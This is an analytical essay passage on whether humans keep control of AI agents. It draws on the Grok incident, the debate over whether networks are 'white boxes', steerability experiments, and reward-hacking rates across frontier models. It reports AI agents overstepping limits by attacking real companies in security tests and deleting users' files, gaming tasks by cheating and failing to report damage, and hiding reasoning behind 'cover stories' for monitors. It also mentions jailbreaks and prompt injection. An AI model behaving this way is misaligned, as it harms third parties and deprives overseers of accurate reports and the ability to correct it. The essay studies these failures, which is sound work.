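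Its chief example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok was under instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. It began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's words, and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. xAI said it wanted a truth-seeking AI, but Musk described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated". Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, which the company did not want. xAI eventually instructed it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

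The episode fits the argument well. xAI owned the model, could read every weight and could give it any instruction, but still did not get the behaviour it wanted. Careless wording can't explain the whole failure, because the instruction required claims to be well substantiated and the remarks were not. The last fix told Grok not to look certain things up, which leaves in place whatever made it inclined to copy its owner.

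The example is weaker as evidence about trained networks in general. Every large developer grows its models in MIRI's sense, and most of their chatbots have never done anything like this, so growing a model cannot be the whole explanation. Grok's posts were also public and grotesque, which made them easy to notice. And people have grown wheat and bred dogs for thousands of years without designing either, with results reliable enough to depend on. "Grown" describes well how developers lost full control, but whether they have enough control depends on how often the product goes wrong, how soon somebody notices and how well the repair works.

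MIRI argues that a few words can "jailbreak" every AI so far, making it behave in ways its developer tried to rule out, and that people often find such wordings within hours of a model's release. It also describes a user who caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, cheating on coding tasks. The model apologised, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. This is what one would expect if training had rewarded passing tests and sometimes failed to catch cheating. The model is old, though, and rates of cheating have changed a good deal since.

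### The white-box reply

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, made the opposite case in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". In the passages that Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they compare AIs with people and treat a human brain as a black box. Parents can offer role models, rewards and punishments, but only from the outside, and children sometimes do the exact opposite of what they are told. Belrose and Pope call a network a "white box" because its developers can read every weight and calculate how to change each one to make a wanted output more likely. The developers also control all of the network's input.

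Belrose and Pope also argued that training would tend to break up a hidden plan to harm people, because gradient descent would repurpose the parts of the network that carried the plan for something more useful to the training objective. They expected even superhuman AI to stay more controllable than humans, since each generation of controllable AIs could help control the next. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose listed more powers that developers have and parents don't. Developers can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, return it to an earlier state, and run as many controlled experiments as they like.

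Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who was much more pessimistic, wanted both sides to drop the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. Developers can see all of a language model's weights and activations and adjust the weights by gradient descent, which nobody can do with a mouse or human brain. But a satisfying explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas people who know the Linux kernel's code can often explain a puzzling behaviour in minutes. Byrnes thought neither fact was enough by itself to make someone an optimist or a pessimist. His own pessimism came mostly from other concerns, including competitive pressure.

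Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar objection. He said having the weights is far from understanding them, and that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, moves slowly. He also thought insight into how networks work would probably show people how to make them more capable before it showed how to make them safe.

Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope argued that adjusting weights directly is a better way to change behaviour than rewards and punishments from outside, and that it works even for someone with no idea how the system functions. Belrose made the same argument in reply to Byrnes.

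This is a real advantage, as the reminder network shows. A manager who wanted a human clerk to write sterner letters could only ask, whereas the training program computes an exact correction for both weights and fits the records almost perfectly in a few steps. The advantage stops once the network fits the records, because every slope is then zero, whether the network relies on days or reminders. Optimisation has nothing left to correct until somebody finds a customer for whom the answer is wrong, which takes testing or some way of seeing which rule the network has adopted. Pope was right that changing behaviour does not require interpretability, but developers still need something like it to know what to change.

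Sam Marks, another researcher, raised a related worry in the comments on Byrnes's post. When people score a model's outputs, training favours what looks good to them over what they want. A model capable enough to slip in an error that its scorers miss can earn a higher score by doing so. More precise optimisation does not help, because the score itself is mistaken.

Byrnes also objected that the essay assumed future AIs would be trained much like the language models of 2023. He pointed out that an AI that keeps learning while in use is no longer the system its developers tested once it has learned something new. Belrose replied that developers can include this later learning in their experiments, and that the argument requires only a white-box training method, such as reinforcement learning, not language models in particular. Even so, developers have relied more since 2023 on rewarding success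 at tasks, which is where a faulty score does the most damage.

The comparison with humans also sets a low standard, because a network might be easier to control than a person and still not be controlled well enough for its job. Employers do not read their employees' brains, but they have contracts, courts, long experience of human nature, and staff who work at human speed.

### How much developers could see by late 2026

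Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory for questions like the one about the apple in under a decade. Three years later, they had useful tools that can locate patterns of activity inside a network that go with a particular idea, and strengthen or weaken those patterns to shift the output. Researchers can also trace some answers back to training examples that influenced them.

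These tools fall well short of what programmers have for compiled code. Nobody can print a large model's rules as a compiler prints its instructions, or prove that the model has a given property as CompCert's developers did for their compiler. Evaluators' methods reflect this. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, it examined what the models wrote and did, using another language model to flag suspicious runs and people to check transcripts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that even a model's written reasoning was a poor guide. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

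### Whether capability lowers steerability

If control over trained networks weakens as they improve, more capable models should be harder to steer. Steerability is how reliably developers or users can shift a model's behaviour towards what they intend. Hoscilowicz (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, because those steps help with almost any goal.

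Hoscilowicz gave 76 written scenarios to versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Qwen3 is a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Its "instruct" models are trained to follow instructions, and its "thinking" models are trained to reason at greater length. The scenarios invite behaviour such as dodging a shutdown, evading monitoring or copying oneself to another machine. Each prompt ended with one of two short instructions. The first prioritised finishing the task without interruption and encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act. The second forbade deception, resistance to shutdown, copying and similar behaviour. A separate model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the behaviour that the scenario invited.

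| Qwen3 model | Encouraging ending | Forbidding ending | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 30B base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 4B instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 30B instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 4B thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

A sentence or so at the end of a prompt changed the larger instruct model's score from 81.69% to 2.82%. The base models' scores changed much less, so the later training produced most of the steerability. In both the instruct and thinking models, the larger version showed less of the forbidden behaviour, the opposite of what a collapse of control would look like.

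The result about size is fragile. The percentages are consistent with 71 scored answers, so 2.82% and 4.23% would be two answers and three. Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few points. The study measures steerability as the difference between results under the two endings. By that measure, the larger model did better in the instruct version and worse in the other two. Part of the drop under the forbidding ending came from plain refusals, which made up 19.72% of the larger instruct model's answers. Both sizes are small compared with the leading models of 2026, and the models only wrote about what they would do.

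Every prompt in the experiment had one of the two endings, so the results show how far an instruction can push a model, but not what the model does by default, when nobody thinks to give one. Control engineers call a state reachable if some sequence of inputs can take the system there. Hoscilowicz found that both compliant and defiant answers are reachable with a few words. An operator also needs to know that ordinary inputs, including ones that nobody planned, will not produce defiant answers.

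A model that obeys anybody is highly steerable but may still be out of its developer's control. Belrose and Pope argued that jailbreaks are not evidence against control, because a jailbreak is itself a way for a person to control an AI. Marks replied that a jailbreak shows the attacker succeeding in controlling the AI and the developer failing to. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised from unauthorised steerability, and argues that the two tend to rise together in models with downloadable weights, because the same fine-tuning that makes a model safer can make it more dangerous.

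Steering by prompt looks less reliable in tests where agents carry out tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment at the security firm Dreadnode in which 22 leading models each attempted 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. With no warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, for example by searching the web for published solutions. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. A few sentences had a large effect, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four the warnings raised the rate. Each model had one run per exercise and prompt, so a rise in a single model may reflect only one or two runs. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the software that ran the test.

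### Cheating rates across models

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, published a comparison of more capable models, 20 in all. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines "reward hacking" as cheating to complete an ordinary task. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated this way, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

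GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and rates for the four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs.

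The rate did not simply rise with capability, or the strongest models would be at the bottom of this list. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5, though the estimates are imprecise and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. AISI had also found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, in which every model tried to cheat some of the time, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal alongside capability. MIRI claims that deception grows as models become more capable, but it bases this largely on models from 2024 and 2025.

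These figures support the view that people keep control. They suggest that developers who work at the problem can reduce cheating while capability rises. Customers can now use a published table to choose, which gives developers a commercial reason to continue. Faisal quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, who told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default".

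There are still reasons for caution. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better, and MIRI cites research from 2025 in which models did so. Results also vary with the task. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026), AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than two older OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier release than the one that tops Gray Swan's list. Harm can also grow while the rate of cheating stays steady, because a more capable agent can find shortcuts that are harder to detect and is given more important work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

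### The models that nobody outside can test

Gray Swan can rank only the models it can access, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

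They attribute this behaviour to how models are trained. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, and as models improve, they also get better at scoring well in ways nobody intended, including by getting around safety measures. Developers used to catch some of this by reading a model's written reasoning. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now show less of their reasoning, and some produce a harmless-sounding "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

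This evidence is hard to weigh. The sources are anonymous, the report gives no rates to compare with Gray Swan's, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to contact a journalist. But two dozen is a lot of people, they are close to the systems, and neither company's reply disputed what they described. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Its alignment lead had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

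The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. If companies release only the models they judge controllable enough, public models will have moderate or falling rates of cheating even while the strongest models get harder to manage. Tests of released models therefore cannot rule out that control weakens at the frontier. But they do show that greater capability does not always weaken control, since a model that behaved alarmingly can have a better-behaved successor.

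Holding a model back is also a way of keeping control, and perhaps an effective one while it lasts. But it is hard to call this control by default, because the company gives up revenue to do it. Several employees who spoke to Mills feared that their executives would choose the revenue.

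## Instructions in ordinary language: what the agent fills in

At the next level, the owner of the billing firm writes the request and decides which files and accounts the agent can access. Requests in ordinary language rarely specify everything the agent should do, so control at this level depends on how well the agent fills the gaps and on what happens when it fills them badly.

### One request, many tidy folders

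Suppose the firm has used its invoice application for a year, and the owner tells an agent to "clean up the project folder", which holds 40 files. If the agent only keeps, archives or deletes each file, there are 3⁴⁰ possible outcomes, or about 12 billion billion. A vast number of them fit the instruction. The agent could remove duplicates, archive last year's work, or delete any files that nobody has opened since the spring.

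Like the request for the invoice program, this request is not a full specification, since two agents could both follow it and leave very different folders. Yet the owner has firm views about the outcome, including some they will notice only when the agent violates them.

| Limit the owner did not state | What may follow if the agent misses it |
|---|---|
| Keep anything that has no other copy | The only record of a disputed invoice disappears |
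| Keep files that other programs read | Reminders stop going out, and nobody knows why |
| Keep records that the law requires | The firm has nothing to show a tax inspector two years later |
| Leave other people's current work alone | An employee loses a day's changes |
| Stay inside the folder | The agent follows a link to a shared drive and tidies the accountant's files |
| Stop if a step fails | The agent switches to a rougher method and destroys what it meant to move |

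The employee will complain the same afternoon, but the missing tax records may go unnoticed until the inspector asks for them.

Writing these limits into the request would help, but there would always be more to add. Deciding what to do with every file would be about as much work for the owner as doing the cleaning by hand.

People give each other equally vague instructions every day. An office assistant knows that tax records matter, and asks about files they're unsure of. An agent has picked up much of the same background from its training text and can often guess what the owner would want. Without a specification, the owner relies on the agent's judgment rather than on a compiler's rules, but this doesn't show that the owner has lost control.

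Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, asked whether people who program only for their own use would still need code once they could describe a task in words. Sarkar listed control among the reasons they might, since a programming language is more predictable than a prompt. Sarkar also expected people to stop writing scripts for one-off jobs, because a model could change the data directly. They would then have no script to read before the data changes, and would have to check the result some other way.

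### Actions generated at run time

The computer scientist Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A process is a running program. People settled its responses, however complicated, before it started, whereas an agent works out what to do as it goes.

Foster treats this as a matter of degree and distinguishes four stages, which the folder can illustrate. A script that deletes every file with a certain ending is a fixed procedure. If the owner can set an age limit for the files, it becomes a procedure with parameters. A planner takes a list of permitted operations and their exact effects and finds a sequence that brings the folder under a certain size. The agent also decides what counts as clutter, which tools to use, and what to do when one fails.

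Somebody can inspect the script before it runs, but the agent's plan for this folder doesn't exist until the owner asks for it, so testers can examine only the system that generates plans. Agents also differ from older planning software. Foster notes that a spacecraft was generating its own plans a quarter of a century ago. Engineers had given that software a formal model of its actions and their effects, whereas an agent often has to find out what a tool does, and whether anyone can undo it, while acting.

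Foster also separates capability from authority. Being able to delete a database does not give an agent permission to delete it for every purpose. Operating systems check whether a user may delete a file, but they cannot represent permission that depends on the purpose. The agent also uses the same machinery to interpret its owner's instructions and the files it reads, so a sentence planted in a customer's attachment can redirect it. This attack is known as prompt injection.

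### Thirty breakdowns of control

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied what happens when an agent crosses limits that people rely on. Yan took the cases from public reports on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The reports concerned the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). A broad search found 1,161 reports, and a script ranked them by signs of a serious action, a stated expectation and an attempt to step in. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked reports that an earlier, smaller search had not covered. The two searches yielded 30 episodes in total.

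In five of the episodes, people had treated a written instruction as if software enforced it. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent, in effect, to leave recent notes alone and to list old ones before deleting any. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated instruction was easy to misread, so Yan counts the case as partly an ambiguous request. In another episode, a Claude Code agent failed to move some folders and deleted the originals instead, destroying five project directories. It had used a reversible method earlier in the same session.

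The most common problem, ahead of vague or ignored instructions, was that people couldn't see what a control covered. This happened in 17 episodes, even though the control worked as its makers had built it. One user kept safety rules in a subfolder, unaware that Claude Code loaded them only when it opened files with one particular tool. The agent used a different tool, and a corrupted file reached the backups. In five more episodes, people didn't know that the agent had a particular ability. Only three episodes involved a firm control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one of them, Gemini CLI displayed a list of forbidden commands as active but did not enforce it.

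People noticed the problem during the action in nine episodes, after it but before further effects in five, and only after damage in 16. When they intervened, they contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in eight. In the rest, they made no attempt or the outcome is unknown. One user typed "STOP" at an agent that was making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any. To recover, people often had to work out which version of the files or the conversation was the real one. Those who described changing their habits mostly moved from written rules to mechanisms they could inspect, such as a check that runs before every write.

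These counts can't show how often agents cross a limit, since people rarely file a report when an agent stays within its limits. No one in the sample noticed a problem before the action began, partly because the study included only cases with an action or a failed control that had real consequences. Yan also did all the coding alone. The study is better evidence about how these failures happen. Most of these users were experienced developers, yet many could not tell which of their limits the software enforced and which the model only read.

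### When the owner changes the request

Being in control includes being able to change a goal, and people who work with agents do so constantly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested how well models keep up. They represent a request as a set of goals, *G*, to which the user can add a goal or from which the user can delete one. Replacing goal *g* with *g′* gives

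(*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}

For example, the owner asks the agent to delete drafts more than a year old, changes that to two years, tells it to skip the contracts, and later withdraws that exception. Only the two-year rule should remain. If the agent still spares the contracts, an abandoned part of the request is still affecting the outcome, which the researchers call intent drift.

They took tasks with gradable answers, in areas such as programming, mathematics and database queries, and turned each into a conversation that reached the original request through a series of changes. On 627 calibration tasks, one model's mean score fell from 0.476 in the easiest conversations to 0.384 in the hardest. The hardest conversations had up to five discarded values for each goal and up to five withdrawn constraints.

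The hardest conversations were also nearly three times as long, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether length alone could explain the drop. On a separate set of 125 tasks, the mean score was 0.778 when the model received the final request in a single message, 0.734 in a long conversation where nothing changed, and 0.469 in an equally long one with revisions. Most of the loss therefore came from the revisions.

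All eight models in the main comparison did worse after revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59.2% of the tasks when given the final request directly, and 18.4% after the hardest conversations. Everyday losses are probably smaller, because the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026 and few owners revise the same instruction five times.

The researchers improved results by adding a step that maintains a list of the user's current goals and drops any conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones. The mean score on the 125 tasks rose from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the score for a single clear message. Even with that list, the model had the old conversation in its input and continued to make mistakes.

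### Security tests that reached real systems

The most serious recent cases involve instructions that were wrong as well as incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

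| Model | What it did outside the test | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one; in the most aggressive run, it deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
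| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal any of this, and no sign that a model was pursuing a goal other than the exercise. It also judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything.

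None of the prompts named the systems the models were allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of what was in and out of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Later experiments partly support this. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. When Opus 4.7 was given a firm note that it had no permission, it left the real company alone every time.

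Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with a working way out, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply chain for evaluations, because one outside partner had built all four tests.

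In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it took a harsher view and found biased reasoning and recklessness. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the run on its own, judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention the possibility but hardly changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet deterred it from its original plan. The internal model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it later looked less reassuring because the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

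The best evidence that the model matters comes from giving different models the same situation. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference between the models is stronger evidence than the absolute rates, which mean little because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly suspected that it wasn't real.

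A British case supports the same conclusion. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them not to use it. A faulty connection therefore can't explain this case, though an unstated limit may be part of the explanation. The testers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

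The fault lay in all three places, and correcting any one of them might have prevented much of the harm. Closing the connection is the most dependable fix because it works regardless of what the model infers about its surroundings. A better instruction works only while the model gives it enough weight, and better training makes such failures less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

Commercial pressure also contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The other left them out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now regards removing the exercises as a mistake. Asking is one of the few ways an agent can find out about a limit before crossing it, though an owner with a vague request might well prefer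 an agent that starts work without asking.

### Better guesses, quick corrections and hard limits

Older software could not make up for a careless instruction. A script that deletes old files will delete tax records along with the rest, whereas an agent can read the files, recognise the tax records and leave them alone. This gives people who can't write exact instructions more control, and the gain, though still incomplete, should grow as models improve. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

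People can also correct a misunderstanding in seconds, using ordinary language. The evidence suggests that restating the whole request works better than adding another amendment. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, where an agent used tools, the loss from earlier revisions did not appear when the user restated the final request at the end. Anthropic's scope reminder also worked best when it was recent. But restating a goal helps only if the owner has noticed that something is wrong, and it doesn't bring back a deleted file. If the agent has passed part of the job to other agents, the correction has to reach them too.

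The strongest reply is that the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's understanding for everything. Foster describes a "safety envelope", a set of acceptable states, *S*<sub>safe</sub>. An agent stays within the envelope if every state it could reach, under any plan it might generate, is in *S*<sub>safe</sub>. Checking every possible plan may be hopeless, but engineers can instead put a small, trusted mechanism between the agent and the world, such as a sandbox that confines it to certain files or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions. They then have to verify only that mechanism, because the limit holds whatever plan the agent generates.

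The folder's owner could keep the original for 30 days and have the agent work on a copy, with no access to other drives or the internet. Most of this is ordinary computing practice, so it counts in favour of control by default. Foster notes that older systems already have the individual mechanisms, but engineers have not yet fully integrated them around agents.

It matters that the mechanism really is independent of the agent. Anthropic tested the checker in Claude Code that reviews an agent's proposed actions before they run. The checker would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked so like a normal exercise. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. That reasoning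 had led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated.

Simpler controls can also fail, as Gemini CLI's list of forbidden commands did, or be too strict. In three of Yan's episodes, an agent's safeguards blocked actions that the user had clearly authorised, and the user had no way to approve them. Having the agent ask for approval before every risky step avoids this, but somebody then has to read a great many requests carefully.

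A hard limit has to be exact, like Rust's rules about memory. Software can keep an agent from changing anything outside the folder, but it can't stop the agent from deleting files the owner will later need, because nobody can list those in advance. Keeping the original for 30 days protects the employee who notices that afternoon that a day's work is missing, but it doesn't help the owner when the tax inspector calls two years later.

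## Chains of agents: how much intent is lost at each hand-over

A user's request may pass through several agents before one of them acts on it. In July 2026 a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent (an agent that takes instructions from another agent) instead deleted most of the user's home directory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *MASDRIFT* and report that OpenAI traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, access that the user's request had not authorised.

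Each hand-over in a delegation chain can lose or change part of the request. Control loss is the share of the operator's intent that the last agent in the chain doesn't carry out. The claim that control weakens with each level often rests on a short calculation, and its result depends heavily on how much checking happens along the way.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each hand-over loses a share ε of whatever intent reaches it. One hand-over leaves 1 − ε of the original, two leave (1 − ε)², and after *k* hand-overs the control loss is

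1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

Now suppose that somebody checks each hand-over and puts right a share *c* of the losses. Only ε(1 − *c*) gets through each time, and the control loss becomes

1 − (1 − ε(1 − *c*))^*k*

| Loss at each hand-over | After 5 hand-overs | After 10 hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, no checking | 14.1% | 26.3% |
| 3%, checks catch four losses in five | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 10%, no checking | 41.0% | 65.1% |
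| 10%, checks catch four losses in five | 9.6% | 18.3% |

The argument from abstraction is right that longer chains always lose more intent if the checks are equally good. But checking a ten-step chain well preserves more intent than cutting it to five steps without checks. When the losses are small, the total is roughly the number of steps times the loss that the checks miss at each step, so control weakens only if chains lengthen faster than that loss per step shrinks.

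The formula assumes that losses at different hand-overs are independent. It would overstate the total loss if the part of a request most easily lost disappeared at the first hand-over, because later ones would have less to lose, and it would understate the loss if one misunderstanding led to another. It also assumes that lost intent is never recovered, although an agent that can read the original request might restore what an earlier agent dropped.

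The lower loss with checks depends on checkers that don't share the makers' faults. If half of the losses come from a misreading that the checker shares, and so never notices, each hand-over loses 1.8% of the intent instead of 0.6%, and ten hand-overs lose 16.6% instead of 5.8%. Companies often use an AI model to check its own work or another model's, as with the agents that reviewed code in the Bun rewrite.

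The formula also gives every part of the intent equal weight. For the billing firm, a missing 3% could be the colour of a button or the instruction "don't send anything yet".

### Control loss in firms

Economists applied this arithmetic to human organisations long before AI agents existed. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) uses cumulative control loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit. It draws on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture from one to the next. In one series, 18 people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl ended up as a cat. Orders passing down through a firm, and information about shop-floor conditions passing back up, change in much the same way.

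Williamson wrote α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-overs between top and bottom, so α^(*n* − 1) of the intent survives, which is the formula above with α = 1 − ε. If every manager has *s* subordinates, the firm has *s*^(*n* − 1) production workers, and its output is

*Q* = θ(α*s*)^(*n* − 1)

where θ is what one worker would produce with no control loss. With *s* = 5 and α = 0.9, one more level multiplies the workforce by 5 but the output by only 4.5. Wages therefore rise faster than output, and beyond some size another level costs more than it earns.

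In this model, control loss limits the firm but doesn't ruin it. With six levels, 59% of the top manager's intent reaches the bottom, yet the firm produces far more than the manager could alone. Someone who directs a large team of agents could likewise have less control over each agent and still achieve more.

Economists disagreed about whether control loss limits how large a firm can grow. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, reviews the debate, including a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian in which managers both supervise and produce, and control loss does not stop the firm growing. *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, by McAfee and McMillan (1990), found a limit with a different cause. In its model, subordinates profit from knowing things that their superiors don't, and the resulting inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy.

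*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) gives the answer most directly relevant to AI. It shows that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit on a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, but that control loss may limit it if they can. A worker who never knows which day the inspector will come has a reason to work hard all week, not just on the day of the inspection.

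Current AI models often recognise tests, as Anthropic's models did in its simulations of the cybersecurity incidents. Calvo and Wellisz wrote about employees, so applying their argument to agents is an inference. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves at the far end of a real chain, and extra levels can weaken control in this situation. The obvious response is to inspect samples of real work without notice, since real work contains none of the signs that reveal a test. This is easier with software than in a firm, because a monitoring program can read every message that agents exchange.

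Surprise inspection of this kind deals with workers who slack or cheat, but it doesn't help those who misheard the instruction. Williamson argued that control loss would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, because messages still get garbled.

A 2015 conjecture goes further than Williamson in claiming that every organisation, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, reaching a point where the person in charge lacks the information even to find out what is wrong. The conjecture rests on a simulation of one superior and one subordinate, in which poor information leads the superior to ask poor questions and so get worse information. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when they ran longer.

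That is a plausible way for an operator to lose touch with the system, but a weak basis for a general law. In an earlier version of the model, answer quality fell in direct proportion to question quality, and control never collapsed. It collapsed only after the modellers made the answers deteriorate faster than the questions. They acknowledged that the model proves nothing and that other sources of information can postpone the collapse.

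### How often an agent's brief goes wrong

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated ε for agents from 1,012 records of multi-agent runs labelled for coordination failures. If each brief from one agent to another goes off target with probability *q*, the chance of at least one failure in *h* hand-overs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*, which has the same form as the formula for control loss. The paper estimates *q* at 0.061, or about one brief in sixteen. At that rate, 27% of chains with five hand-overs and 47% of chains with ten would contain at least one off-target brief.

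Failures became more common with more hand-overs, as the formula predicted. But nearly all of the evidence came from one of the five agent systems. Failed runs also tend to loop, which adds hand-overs and inflates the estimate. And these percentages don't measure how much intent is lost, because an agent that misunderstands its brief often still returns something useful.

Agents also lose information when they report back up the chain. When a search returned a single result, the agent carried it into its next step 57% of the time. Combining this with the loss in briefing, Rong He calculates that two tiers of agents keep about 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep, and three tiers about 29%. The calculation counts results that the agent was right to ignore as losses, so it probably overstates the loss. Even so, an owner who relies on a lead agent's summary may learn little of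 what the other agents found, which weakens the sensing part of the control loop.

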